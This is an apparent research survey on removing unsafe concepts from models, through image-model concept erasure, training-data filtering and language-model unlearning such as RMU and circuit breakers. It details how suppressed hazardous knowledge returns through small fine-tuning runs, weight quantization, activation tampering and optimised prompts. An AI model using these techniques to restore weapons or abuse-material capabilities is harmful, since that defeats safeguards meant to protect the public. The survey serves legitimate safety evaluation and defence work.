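An edited model may retain much of what the edit was meant to remove, even without further training. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024) tested nine editing methods on six concepts, including nudity, churches and parachutes. All of the edited models could still produce close copies of pictures showing the erased concept. The starting noise that produced these copies was nearly as probable as the noise behind ordinary pictures, so the copies were not flukes. However, the researchers began with the picture they wanted, so their result shows what an edited model can draw, and a user who simply asks for the concept might still not get it.

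An edit can also reveal what the developer wanted to hide. In October 2026, Deng, Li and colleagues reported in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* that they could use just the edited weights and the public original to work out in seconds which concepts a developer had erased and roughly how many. If a developer quietly removes a few private people at their request, the edited model might reveal who they are. A model trained from scratch on filtered data avoids this problem because there is no unedited original to compare it with.

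### The reception of Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, in November 2022. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, reported that the release improved image quality but annoyed many users. The new model made it harder to generate explicit pictures and pictures of celebrities, and it no longer responded to requests for particular artists' styles. Some users accused the company of censorship.

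Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, told users that the company had to choose between a model that could draw children and one that could draw pornography, because allowing both was too dangerous. Users also blamed the filter for the changes to artists and celebrities, but Mostaque said it had caused only the loss of explicit content. He said the other changes came from the way the new version handled text, and that the company had not filtered the artists out.

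According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*, Mostaque also told critics that people could fine-tune the model on explicit content themselves. If that is right, the filter restricted the model only as released and did not stop anyone willing to train it further.

Stability AI loosened the filter within weeks, for version 2.1. It explained that the stricter data had improved pictures of buildings, interiors and wildlife, but that the filter had also wrongly flagged harmless pictures, and that users had to work harder to get good results with people. The looser filter still removed adult content. The company fine-tuned version 2.0 on the new selection instead of running the full training again, and reported better anatomy and hands.

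Filtering out too much is therefore much easier to correct than filtering out too little. The developer can add the missing pictures later with some fine-tuning, instead of having to make the model forget. But if the model's weights are open, outsiders can add the missing pictures just as easily.

### Filters that remove too much

OpenAI filtered violent and sexual pictures out of the training data for DALL·E 2, its closed image generator. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company set its filters to catch nearly all of the bad pictures, even if that meant losing many good ones, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those pictures broke no rule.

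To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier model, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on the filtered data and the other on the unfiltered data. Stable Diffusion 2.0 lacks such a matched comparison. The filtered version of GLIDE generally produced less explicit and violent content when asked for it, but OpenAI gave no figures, so we can't compare the result with that of an edit.

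In the same comparison, OpenAI unexpectedly found that filtering could worsen gender bias. When asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, but the filtered model drew almost only men. OpenAI then found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and that of "man" by only 6%. It suspected that pictures of women in the original data were sexualised more often and that the classifiers themselves were biased.

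OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Dogs are now only a third of the data. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. For real pictures, OpenAI trained a small classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and set the weight to

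P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture).

If the classifier gives an 80% chance that a picture came from the unfiltered set, pictures like it are four times as common there as in the filtered set, so the picture gets a weight of 4. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" returned to within about 1% of their original values. But the method can only reweight pictures that passed the filter, so it can restore the number of women in the data without restoring the variety of the pictures that showed them.

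OpenAI later loosened its filters, much as Stability AI had done. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that it relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and added narrower ones for particularly serious categories. This gave it more training data and reduced the bias against pictures of women. An early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce sexual content, and OpenAI dealt with that partly by checking prompts and finished pictures. It could use a weaker data filter because every request had to go through its own service.

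### Combining concepts the model saw separately

Mostaque's choice between children and pornography concerned what researchers call composition, a model's ability to combine concepts that appeared only separately in its training data. A model trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses can draw an astronaut on a horse even if no training picture showed one. Similarly, removing child sexual abuse material from the training data isn't enough to prevent a model from generating it, because a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult sexual content might combine the two. To prevent that by filtering, the developer has to remove at least one of those two categories.

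Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested removing images of children from a model's training data. They preferred this to filtering sexual content because the concept of a child is narrower and easier to define. Removing all images of people would be safer still, but an earlier model trained that way could not draw people, and few users would want such a model.

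The first difficulty is finding the pictures with children. The researchers compared more than 20 automatic methods on hand-labelled datasets. The best one, which used both the picture and its caption, found 93.9% of the pictures with children but also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without them.

One of the study's two training sets had about 2.27 million pictures, of which an estimated 161,000, or about 7%, showed children. The filter missed 6.1% of these, leaving about 9,800 in the set. It also discarded 27.2% of the whole dataset, so most of the pictures it removed did not show children. In a dataset of billions of pictures, the same filter would miss millions of pictures of children.

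Creţu and colleagues then trained image models from scratch, with the same architecture as the first Stable Diffusion, on filtered and unfiltered versions of two datasets. They kept everything else as similar as they could. Testing for abuse material would have been illegal and unethical, so they tested for a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. Like abuse material, this requires the model to combine a child with something else that remains in the data after filtering. Human raters judged whether each picture showed a child wearing glasses.

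If a model succeeds in a share r of its pictures, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The researchers measured protection as the smallest n that raises this chance to 95%. For the filtered models, n was never more than 12, and an n of 12 corresponds to success in a little over a fifth of pictures. Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, reports that the filter added up to about 10 attempts. The children in the pictures also looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered models. The filter therefore had an effect, but someone using a closed service with no other safeguards could get around it in minutes.

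In open-weight models, the protection disappeared after a short round of fine-tuning. The filtered models then needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones, though the children in their images still looked about three years older.

A better detector would not have solved this second problem. To imitate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues chose a cartoon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained, so the training data could not have included it. They could not get the model to draw the character by prompting. After they fine-tuned the model on the character, 87 of 100 pictures showed it wearing glasses, so the model had combined the new concept with one it already knew. Perfect filtering might therefore completely prevent people from producing a concept by prompting a closed model, but it would not stop people who can fine-tune an open model on the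 missing pictures.

These results depend on how well glasses stand in for something much worse. The real content may be harder for a model to produce, but the researchers could not test this. Their models were also small, and their training sets had 2.3 million and 34.3 million pictures before filtering, compared with billions for Stable Diffusion. They expect larger models to be easier to misuse, because more children would slip through the filter and the models would generalise better. Their results fit this, since the model trained on more pictures needed 9 attempts and the other needed 12. But two datasets are weak evidence, and they differed in more than size.

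### What filtering does to related concepts

Removing pictures of children from the training data can also change what a model learns about other things in those pictures. Creţu and colleagues asked their models for a "playground", a "mother" and a "woman", using two datasets. On the dataset that contained only pictures with faces, the filtered model had more trouble drawing playgrounds. The researchers suspect that filtering out the children also removed most of the playgrounds. On the other dataset, where most pictures contained no people, filtering did not affect playgrounds.

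The filtered models also drew noticeably older mothers. Koltermann adds that the unfiltered models had often drawn mothers with babies, and the babies disappeared after filtering, as expected. On the face dataset, women and mothers looked more like paintings and less like photographs.

A filter with fewer false alarms did not clearly help. On one dataset it corrected the age of the mothers and the painted look of the women, but on the other it made playgrounds harder for the model to draw and mothers more stylised. A standard measure of overall picture quality changed significantly in only two cases, so it missed most of these effects. As with ESD, developers have to guess which neighbouring concepts to test, then test them one by one.

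### Comparing the two approaches

None of these studies tests an edit and a filter in the same way. Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned edited models on pictures that lacked the erased concept, which simulates bringing it back by accident. Creţu and colleagues simulated a deliberate attack by fine-tuning filtered models on pictures that contained the filtered concept.

A filter should do better than an edit at keeping a concept from returning by accident. If nearly all pictures of the concept are missing from the training data, later training on unrelated pictures, such as trout and roses, has little to revive. The closest to a direct comparison is still Jain and colleagues' plot-twist experiment, which also favoured leaving the material out, but its new training data did contain twists. Nobody seems to have tested this directly for images by training two matched models, one on filtered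 data and one edited after training, and then fine-tuning both on the same unrelated pictures.

Neither an edit nor a filter holds up well against a deliberate attack on an open-weight image model, because the model can learn what one thing looks like from a modest number of examples. A filter still has one advantage, since the attacker must find suitable pictures, whereas many edits can be defeated without them. That could be a real obstacle for some concepts, but pictures of children, celebrities and adult nudity are easy to find.

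UCE complicates this ranking, because it takes very little compute and yet its edits to names survived accidental fine-tuning almost perfectly. A company that runs a closed model and wants to stop it from drawing particular people would gain very little by retraining on filtered data. The case for filtering is stronger for something like nudity, which doesn't depend on any one word, and for which the edits that remove the most also tend not to last.

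### How developers now use both

Large developers have mostly stopped choosing between editing a model and filtering its data. For closed models, they tend to combine filtered data with checks on requests and outputs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes filters for explicit training data and several layers that block prompts and finished pictures, but mentions no edit to the weights. In a test with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, one of the two new models would have shown users an unsafe picture in 1.1% of cases.

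For sexual content, the system blocked 89.1% of the test prompts, answered 10.4% with a safe picture and let 0.5% through. Some of the blocking happens before the model draws anything, so these figures can't show how much the data filter contributed. Microsoft doesn't appear to rely on data filtering alone, since its *MAI-Image-2.6 Model Card* assumes that image models can still produce harmful content despite filtered data and content classifiers.

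Developers of open-weight models can't rely on blocking, so they have more reason to combine filtering with edits. Stability AI now says it screens its training data and also uses safety fine-tuning and "safety LoRAs", which are small sets of additional weights.

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) gives the most detailed account. The company filtered pornography, nudity and known abuse material out of the training data for its FLUX.2 models, then edited the models with several rounds of fine-tuning to suppress particular concepts. An outside firm, Cinder, tested them with nearly 4,000 prompts that sought abuse material or sexual pictures of real people without their consent. The released models had 77% to 98% fewer vulnerabilities than versions from before the safety fine-tuning was complete. Those earlier versions were presumably trained on the same filtered data, so the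 filter alone must have left quite a lot for the later edits to remove.

Black Forest Labs also reported less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities in its model as in other popular open-weight models. The company commissioned the test, but human labellers judged the pictures and the gap is large. It has since moved on to a newer model, FLUX 3, which it placed on the EU market in July (Black Forest Labs, 2026).

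The FLUX.2 test did not measure whether the protections survive fine-tuning. Black Forest Labs expects them to be harder to remove than those of other models, and the filtered data may well help. But the company's suppression step is a form of fine-tuning, and in Suriyakumar and colleagues' tests, edits made purely by fine-tuning failed most often.

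## How do edits suppress dangerous knowledge in a language model, and why does it return?

Unlearning can cut a language model's score on questions about hazardous biology from 64% to 30%, close to chance, while leaving its general knowledge almost intact. In 2024 several research groups showed that the score comes back after a little further training, in one case on just ten examples that were not part of the text used to make the model forget. These results and most of the evidence from 2026 indicate that the edits mainly disrupt how a model uses its knowledge and leave most of that knowledge in the weights.

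### A stand-in for weapons knowledge

Researchers can't publish real weapons secrets to test whether models have forgotten them. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) offered a substitute, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of four-option questions that cost more than $200,000 to write. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) gives the usual count as 3,668 questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

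The questions cover knowledge that leads up to something dangerous, lies close to it or forms one component of it. The benchmark includes reverse genetics, a set of techniques for reconstructing viruses, but not instructions for making smallpox. Experts also removed any question they thought too sensitive to release. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the rejected biology questions private and used them to check whether the public questions were a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge. Two models scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning.

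A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score does not show that it could combine the facts it knows to help with one. O'Brien and colleagues scored 46% on the biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. A model that knew no biology could therefore use this strategy to beat an unlearned model that scores 30%, which hints that unlearning does something other than make a model ignorant.

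### Scrambling the model's internal signals

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the method most later tests have targeted, trains the model to produce junk activations whenever the text is about the forbidden subject.

Let h(x) be the edited model's activations at one chosen layer for a token x, and h₀(x) the original model's. RMU picks a random vector u at the start and keeps it fixed. Training then minimises

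average over the forget set of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α × average over the retain set of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖².

The first term pulls activations on hazardous text toward the random vector, and c sets that vector's length. The second term keeps activations on other text close to their original values, and α sets the weight of this term.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and c·u is (6, 8). A token from a virology paper starts at (2, 5), so the first term of the loss is 4² + 3² = 25. A token from an encyclopedia article starts at (1, 2), and the second term is zero. An update that moves the virology token to (6, 8) and the encyclopedia token to (2, 2) lowers the first term by 25 and adds α to the second, so it reduces the total loss if α is below 25.

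The later layers can't process the distorted activations they receive. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, argue mathematically that this lowers the model's confidence in every possible next token, which produces wrong or nonsensical answers. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that once a hazardous term appears, RMU distorts the model's activations for the rest of the prompt, and the model writes gibberish.

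RMU works well on the exam. In Łucki and colleagues' tests of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chatbot with 7 billion weights, it lowered the biology score from 64.4% to 29.9%. The score on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Li and colleagues also found that training just three adjacent layers was enough for CUT, a variant that replaces the random vector with the difference between the model's activations when told it is a novice and when told it is an expert.

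Circuit breaking keeps the two terms but changes the target. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, push the activations on harmful text to be perpendicular to what they used to be. The first term becomes

max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x))),

where the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the example above, (5, −2) would do, because it is at right angles to (2, 5). This avoids having to tune c. Zou and colleagues aimed at harmful answers in general and trained on examples of such answers. Across ten test conditions, the share of harmful requests that Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, complied with fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on average. None of those tests changed the model's weights.

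At each step of latent adversarial training, a program searches for a small change δ to the activations that makes the model more likely to produce the forbidden text. Training then adjusts the weights to meet the usual objective despite that change. An edit that blocks only one route to the knowledge should do badly here, because the program can find another.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, added latent adversarial training to RMU and to a simpler method, then retrained the resulting models on only two examples from the forget set. Retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model for the ordinary versions of the two methods, and still closed 59.9% for the versions with latent adversarial training.

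Fact-editing methods work on a much smaller scale. The best known is ROME, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). As *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes it, ROME finds the middle layers that matter for recalling a fact and adds a simple correction to one matrix there, W′ = W + uvᵀ, where u is a column of numbers and vᵀ a row. It changes one fact at a time, and only in one direction. A developer who edits the answer to "what is Seattle's landmark?" has to make a second edit for "where is the Space Needle?" ROME was designed mainly for studying how models store knowledge, and using it to remove a field like virology would require listing every fact in the field, which nobody could do.

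### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

If an unlearned model answers correctly after retraining, the retraining may have taught it the answers again. To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained on some of the forgotten facts and tested on others that nobody could work out from them. For example, knowing the dates of other events doesn't tell you whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949.

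They also gave a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the true answer to a question and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The edit has removed the answer only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

meaning that the two share no information. If the organization had started in 1949 instead, the unlearned weights should not be predictably different.

Deeb and Roger tried to remove facts from a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights using three methods. These were RMU, reversing ordinary training on the forget set, and training the model on wrong answers. The facts came from historical dates, MMLU and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. For each test, they retrained the models on 628 of the facts and asked them about 157 others. The unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

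The 88% figure somewhat overstates the recovery, because random guessing scores 25% on four-option questions. If the original model scored 70%, the unlearned model would score 88% of that, or 61.6%, and would still have regained about 81% of the original's lead over guessing.

Two checks make the result more convincing. Deeb and Roger ran the same retraining on a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays, and it answered only 31.2% of the test questions correctly, so practice with the question format explains little of the result. They also stored birthdays in the first half of another model's layers and trained the second half to suppress them, so they knew the knowledge was only hidden. Retraining raised that model's score from 35% to 83%.

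Unlearning seemed to work better on birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods. Dangerous knowledge usually comes from pretraining, so tests that teach a model fictional facts and then make it forget them may overstate how well an unlearning method works.

### How little it takes

Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU version of Zephyr on only ten examples from the biology retain set, which excludes hazardous material by design, and its score rose from 29.9% to 61.6%. This looks much like the concept resurgence that Suriyakumar and colleagues found in image models. In both cases, the supposedly unrelated data came from the same broad field as the material the edit targeted.

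They also compared unlearning with ordinary refusal training. A version of Zephyr trained to refuse questions about hazardous biology scored 27.9%, and ten examples brought it back to 57.0%. RMU was no more durable. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains the model to make the forget-set answers less likely, did a little better. The model's score returned only to 52.7%, but the edit had already lowered its MMLU score by six points.

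Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, ran the broadest comparison. They used eight methods to make 65 unlearned versions of Llama 3, and tried 11 ways of recovering the biology knowledge from each. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the activations or weights. All fine-tuning used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. The table shows the WMDP biology score for the best version from six of the methods, and its conversation score out of 10.

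| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

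With every method that left the model usable, the suppressed knowledge recovered by at least 30 percentage points. For six of the eight methods, a single training step restored more than 25 points. Only TAR, which trains the model specifically to resist tampering, withstood further training, but it left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

Latent adversarial training did not help here. RMU ended at 57% without it and 64% with it, the reverse of what Sheshadri and colleagues had found. The two studies used different base models, and Che and colleagues tried far more kinds of attack, so it's hard to say which result is more typical.

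### Knowledge that returns when the weights are rounded

Knowledge can also return without any further training. To run a model on cheaper hardware, people often compress it by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that quantization can bring back knowledge that an edit had suppressed.

*QUAIL* (2026) explains why compressing a model by rounding its weights can undo unlearning. Rounding to N bits divides the range of the weights into 2ᴺ equal buckets, and all weights in the same bucket get the same value. Suppose the weights run from −1 to 1 and unlearning moved one of them from 0.30 to 0.31. With 8 bits, each bucket is about 0.008 wide, so the two values land in different buckets and the edit survives. With 4 bits, each bucket is 0.125 wide, so both values fall in the bucket from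 0.25 to 0.375 and rounding erases the difference. If this happens to enough weights, the compressed model is practically the same as the model before unlearning.

Unlearning is vulnerable because it is designed to change the weights as little as possible, to protect the model's other knowledge. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* found that a higher learning rate, which makes larger changes, reduced this vulnerability but could damage the model.

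Some newer methods hold up better when the model's weights are rounded. *KUDA* (2026) introduces one whose effect on WMDP was not consistently reversed at 8 or 4 bits, though the model lost some general ability at 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports a similar gain on news articles and books, using a procedure that perturbs only about 0.1% of the weights. Rounding is predictable, so a developer can test its effects before release, but someone else's fine-tuning is harder to anticipate.

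### What the 2026 tests found

The 2024 studies used models that are now old, and methods have changed since, but relearning is still a problem. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey from July 2026, treats recovery through fine-tuning as a central weakness of the field.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (September 2026) retrained unlearned versions of four models. On three of them, the methods that looked best before retraining let the most knowledge return afterward. On Llama 3.1, the edits that let almost none return (about one percentage point at most) had wrecked the model. TAR showed the same pattern in Che and colleagues' table, so resistance to retraining is a poor measure of success unless the model still works.

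*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026) also describes current methods as easy to reverse. It notes that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo unlearning by accident, and that researchers still poorly understand why.

Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method built to resist retraining, and recovered the knowledge once they tried a wider range of training settings. They also warn that their test can't prove that an edit removed the knowledge. If the edit hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others.

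### Why suppression comes undone

RMU's objective is satisfied once the activations at one layer match the target, even if other layers still store the dangerous knowledge. The easiest solution is for the model to learn to recognise the dangerous subject and add noise when it comes up. Further training can undo this without teaching the subject again. Retraining on some facts also brings back others, because one mechanism was suppressing all of them.

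Łucki and colleagues found direct evidence that knowledge remains in a model after an RMU edit. They altered only the edited model's activations as it ran, and it scored 64.7% on biology, slightly above the original model's 64.4%. The weights had not changed since the edit, so they must still have contained the knowledge. In another test, they traced much of RMU's effect to 0.9% of the weights. Disabling those weights raised the score from 29.9% to 54.0%.

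These results also expose a weakness in an older test. Jain and colleagues defined a capability by what a simple probe can find in a network's activations. RMU works by corrupting those activations, so a probe can find nothing even when the weights still hold the knowledge. Li and colleagues ran such probes on their unlearned models, got results only slightly better than chance, and took this as a sign that the edit had done more than hide the knowledge.

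A low exam score is even weaker evidence that a model has lost knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered Zephyr's WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% by redirecting activations while the model ran. Its MMLU score fell by less than one point. The model had lost no knowledge, since its weights were unchanged, even though these results count as excellent unlearning by the usual measures.

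It is less clear why training procedures so rarely reach the stored knowledge. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites a finding that training after pretraining largely leaves factual knowledge where it was. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes another explanation, for NPO, in which the edited weights sit at the bottom of a narrow valley in the training error, so a small change in almost any direction moves the model back out. The two explanations are compatible, and neither rules out deletion in principle.

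### Is suppression enough if the weights stay private?

Most of these failures require access to the model's weights or activations. Li and colleagues designed their method for closed models, so it seems unfair to fault it for failing against people who have that access. Deeb and Roger themselves accept that making dangerous information hard enough to reach may be sufficient for safety.

Che and colleagues' results mostly support this defence. The best of their five prompt attacks raised the biology score of the circuit-breaking model by only 2 percentage points, while tampering raised it by 40. Prompts raised the score by 8 points for RMU and by 14 for ELM, the largest increase from prompts for any method in the table. A developer running any of these models as a closed service would have kept most of the protection.

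A failed prompt attack shows only that the testers didn't find one that works. Li and colleagues tried an automated search on two prompts, and the unlearned model still produced gibberish after more than seven hours of computing. Later the same year, Łucki and colleagues adapted that kind of search to RMU and found prompts that raised the biology score to 53.9%. Finding those prompts required the model's weights, so a customer of a closed service could not simply have done the same. But Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which people got past RMU with prompts they wrote by hand.

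Exam scores may overstate what such an attacker gains, because the questions only require picking one of four options, and help with a real project requires more than that. Some of the prompts that restored the score left the model unable to converse. Others let it converse fluently, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

Tampering tests are still useful to the developer of a closed model because they usually give a cautious estimate of how much suppressed knowledge an unknown prompt might recover. In tests by Che and colleagues, fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of 65 models. It also recovered at least as much as secret attacks developed by the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65.

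The defence fails if customers can fine-tune the model through the service, because ten harmless-looking examples may be enough to restore the knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that the provider repeat the unlearning after each customer's fine-tuning, before deploying the model. That seems workable, though the provider would have to check each time that the unlearning had not also removed what the customer had trained the model to do.

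### Deciding what the model should forget

Even a perfect deletion method would need someone to specify what to delete. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is a problem for unlearning. A developer can remove a particular paper about designing viruses from a training set, but knowledge of how to synthesize a toxic molecule is not an item in any dataset. A model pieces it together from many sources, most of them harmless, and there is no obvious way to turn an open-ended aim like removing that knowledge into a list of documents.

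Li and colleagues' edit preserved scores in college biology and computer science fairly well but greatly lowered them in introductory virology and computer security, which doctors and network defenders need. They had prepared retain sets of ordinary biology and cybersecurity texts to prevent this loss. The edit worked better with general encyclopedia articles, because training on text too close to the forbidden subject tended to restore the model's knowledge of it. This made the useful knowledge closest to that subject, which most needed protection, the hardest to protect.

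They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss. For cybersecurity, they suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved professionals. This lets defenders keep using the original model's knowledge, but it works only for a closed model and requires the developer to decide who counts as a professional.

Standard evaluations can miss this kind of damage. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) criticises benchmarks such as WMDP for testing retained knowledge on subjects far from the forgotten ones. An edit can then look precise because closely related subjects weren't tested. ESD could cause similar damage in image models, degrading images of bananas when it erased Pikachu.

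In *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), the developer lists only what the model should keep, and training makes it forget everything else. The developer therefore doesn't have to anticipate every harmful question. The method might suit a model with one narrow job, such as answering questions about a company's products. For a general assistant, a complete list of what to keep would be at least as hard to write as a list of what to forget.

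Bogen and colleagues also question the usual standard for unlearning, a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. Retraining guarantees that the removed documents had no influence on the weights. But the model may still piece together something similar from the remaining data, as the filtered image models did with children and glasses. Experiments would have to determine how much weapons knowledge a model can reconstruct from the remaining text.

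## Does filtering the training text work better than editing the model?

Filtering withstands further training better than editing does, but estimates of its advantage range from 1.5 times to more than ten times. The strongest evidence for filtering comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who left hazardous biology out of the training text. After 10,000 steps of training on that biology, their models still performed much worse on it than an unfiltered model. In two 2026 experiments with smaller models, though, filtered models caught up after little further training. Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone puts in the prompt.

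### Leaving hazardous biology out

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, varying only the training text. Each had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from ordinary web text, and the last 50 billion included extra instructional and specialist material. They trained the unfiltered model until it scored 50% on the WMDP biology exam, so that it had some knowledge that filtering could keep the other models from learning.

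The filter has two stages. The first is a list of keywords, which a language model compiled from the WMDP forget set. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training set. The rest go to a small classifier, which estimates from the whole text whether a document is hazardous, so a harmless document that uses words like "pathogen" can still be kept. The keyword stage clears 91.58% of documents, so the slower classifier processes only the remaining 8.42%.

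The strongest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the first phase of training and 9.36% in the last. A weaker version used the classifier in the last phase and removed only 4.96% there. Both versions must have discarded a lot of harmless biology. The researchers accepted this because they wanted to miss as little as possible, and they replaced the lost text by repeating some of what remained. They found no overall loss of ability outside biology.

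Test-taking shortcuts can raise scores on the standard exam, so O'Brien and colleagues used two harder versions. One kept only the 868 questions whose answers other language models had failed to guess from the options alone. For the other, which had 1,076 questions, they never showed the model the options together and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately.

Under ordinary questions, filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones edited by circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful text. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice exam, and filtering did slightly better when the model couldn't compare the options, with scores close to chance. Circuit breaking also held up better when the prompt included 16 solved examples, while filtering held up better against prompts optimised by an automated search. These results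 alone would give a developer little reason to retrain a finished model.

### What further training brings back

The difference appeared once O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models. They began with benign fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles that were not specifically about biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. A direct comparison like this seems to be missing for image models.

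In the adversarial test, the researchers trained the models on two passes through the WMDP forget set, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of the missing biology but still performed well below the unfiltered model. The researchers estimate that filtering resisted more than ten times as much training as the best earlier safeguards.

This still costs very little money. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such training run costs about $50 and concludes that anyone with suitable data could reverse the filter for less than $100. The estimate may be somewhat low, since the original runs ended before the filtered models had fully caught up, but doubling or tripling the price would hardly matter to a determined attacker.

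O'Brien and colleagues largely accept this. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run a few thousand more. They think an attacker's real obstacle may be getting good training data, and point to the more than $200,000 spent on WMDP. Actually dangerous material should be harder to obtain than a proxy made for research. But nobody knows how good the data would have to be, so it's hard to say how much of that cost an attacker would have to pay.

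The researchers also tried to misinform the filtered models. They had a language model write two versions of the forget set with false biology, one changed subtly and the other so heavily that it kept bringing in high-school cell biology. They then added these to the last phase of training. The models may have relearned the real subject slightly more slowly, but their exam scores often went up. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the exam.

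### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

A model can use a fact it never learned in training if the fact is in its prompt. Many AI systems can now search the web and add what they find to the prompt, so this is a practical problem for filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models and models with circuit breaking on 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. Models with circuit breaking were less able to answer correctly even then, because the edit disrupts how they process the subject, wherever the information comes from.

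Filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it resist open-book questions and better resist solved examples in the prompt. But none of the defences withstood an attack that first fine-tuned the model and then gave it the abstract.

It is unclear how much the open-book result should worry a developer. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for a passage can also read it, so the model may add little. This argument is strongest when the passage states a simple fact. A capable model might still help by explaining a difficult passage or combining several, and these questions did not test either ability.

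For a closed model, the ability to use supplied information can even be an advantage. The developer could keep the removed material in a separate database and let the model consult it only for approved users, such as vaccine researchers.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They trained a medium-sized model on data from which a classifier had removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a matching model on the same number of unfiltered examples. The filtered model answered 30.8% of WMDP questions correctly, compared with 33.7% for the unfiltered model, a difference they describe as a 33% reduction.

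The calculation starts from the 25% that a model would score by guessing. The share of the lead over guessing that remained after filtering is

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

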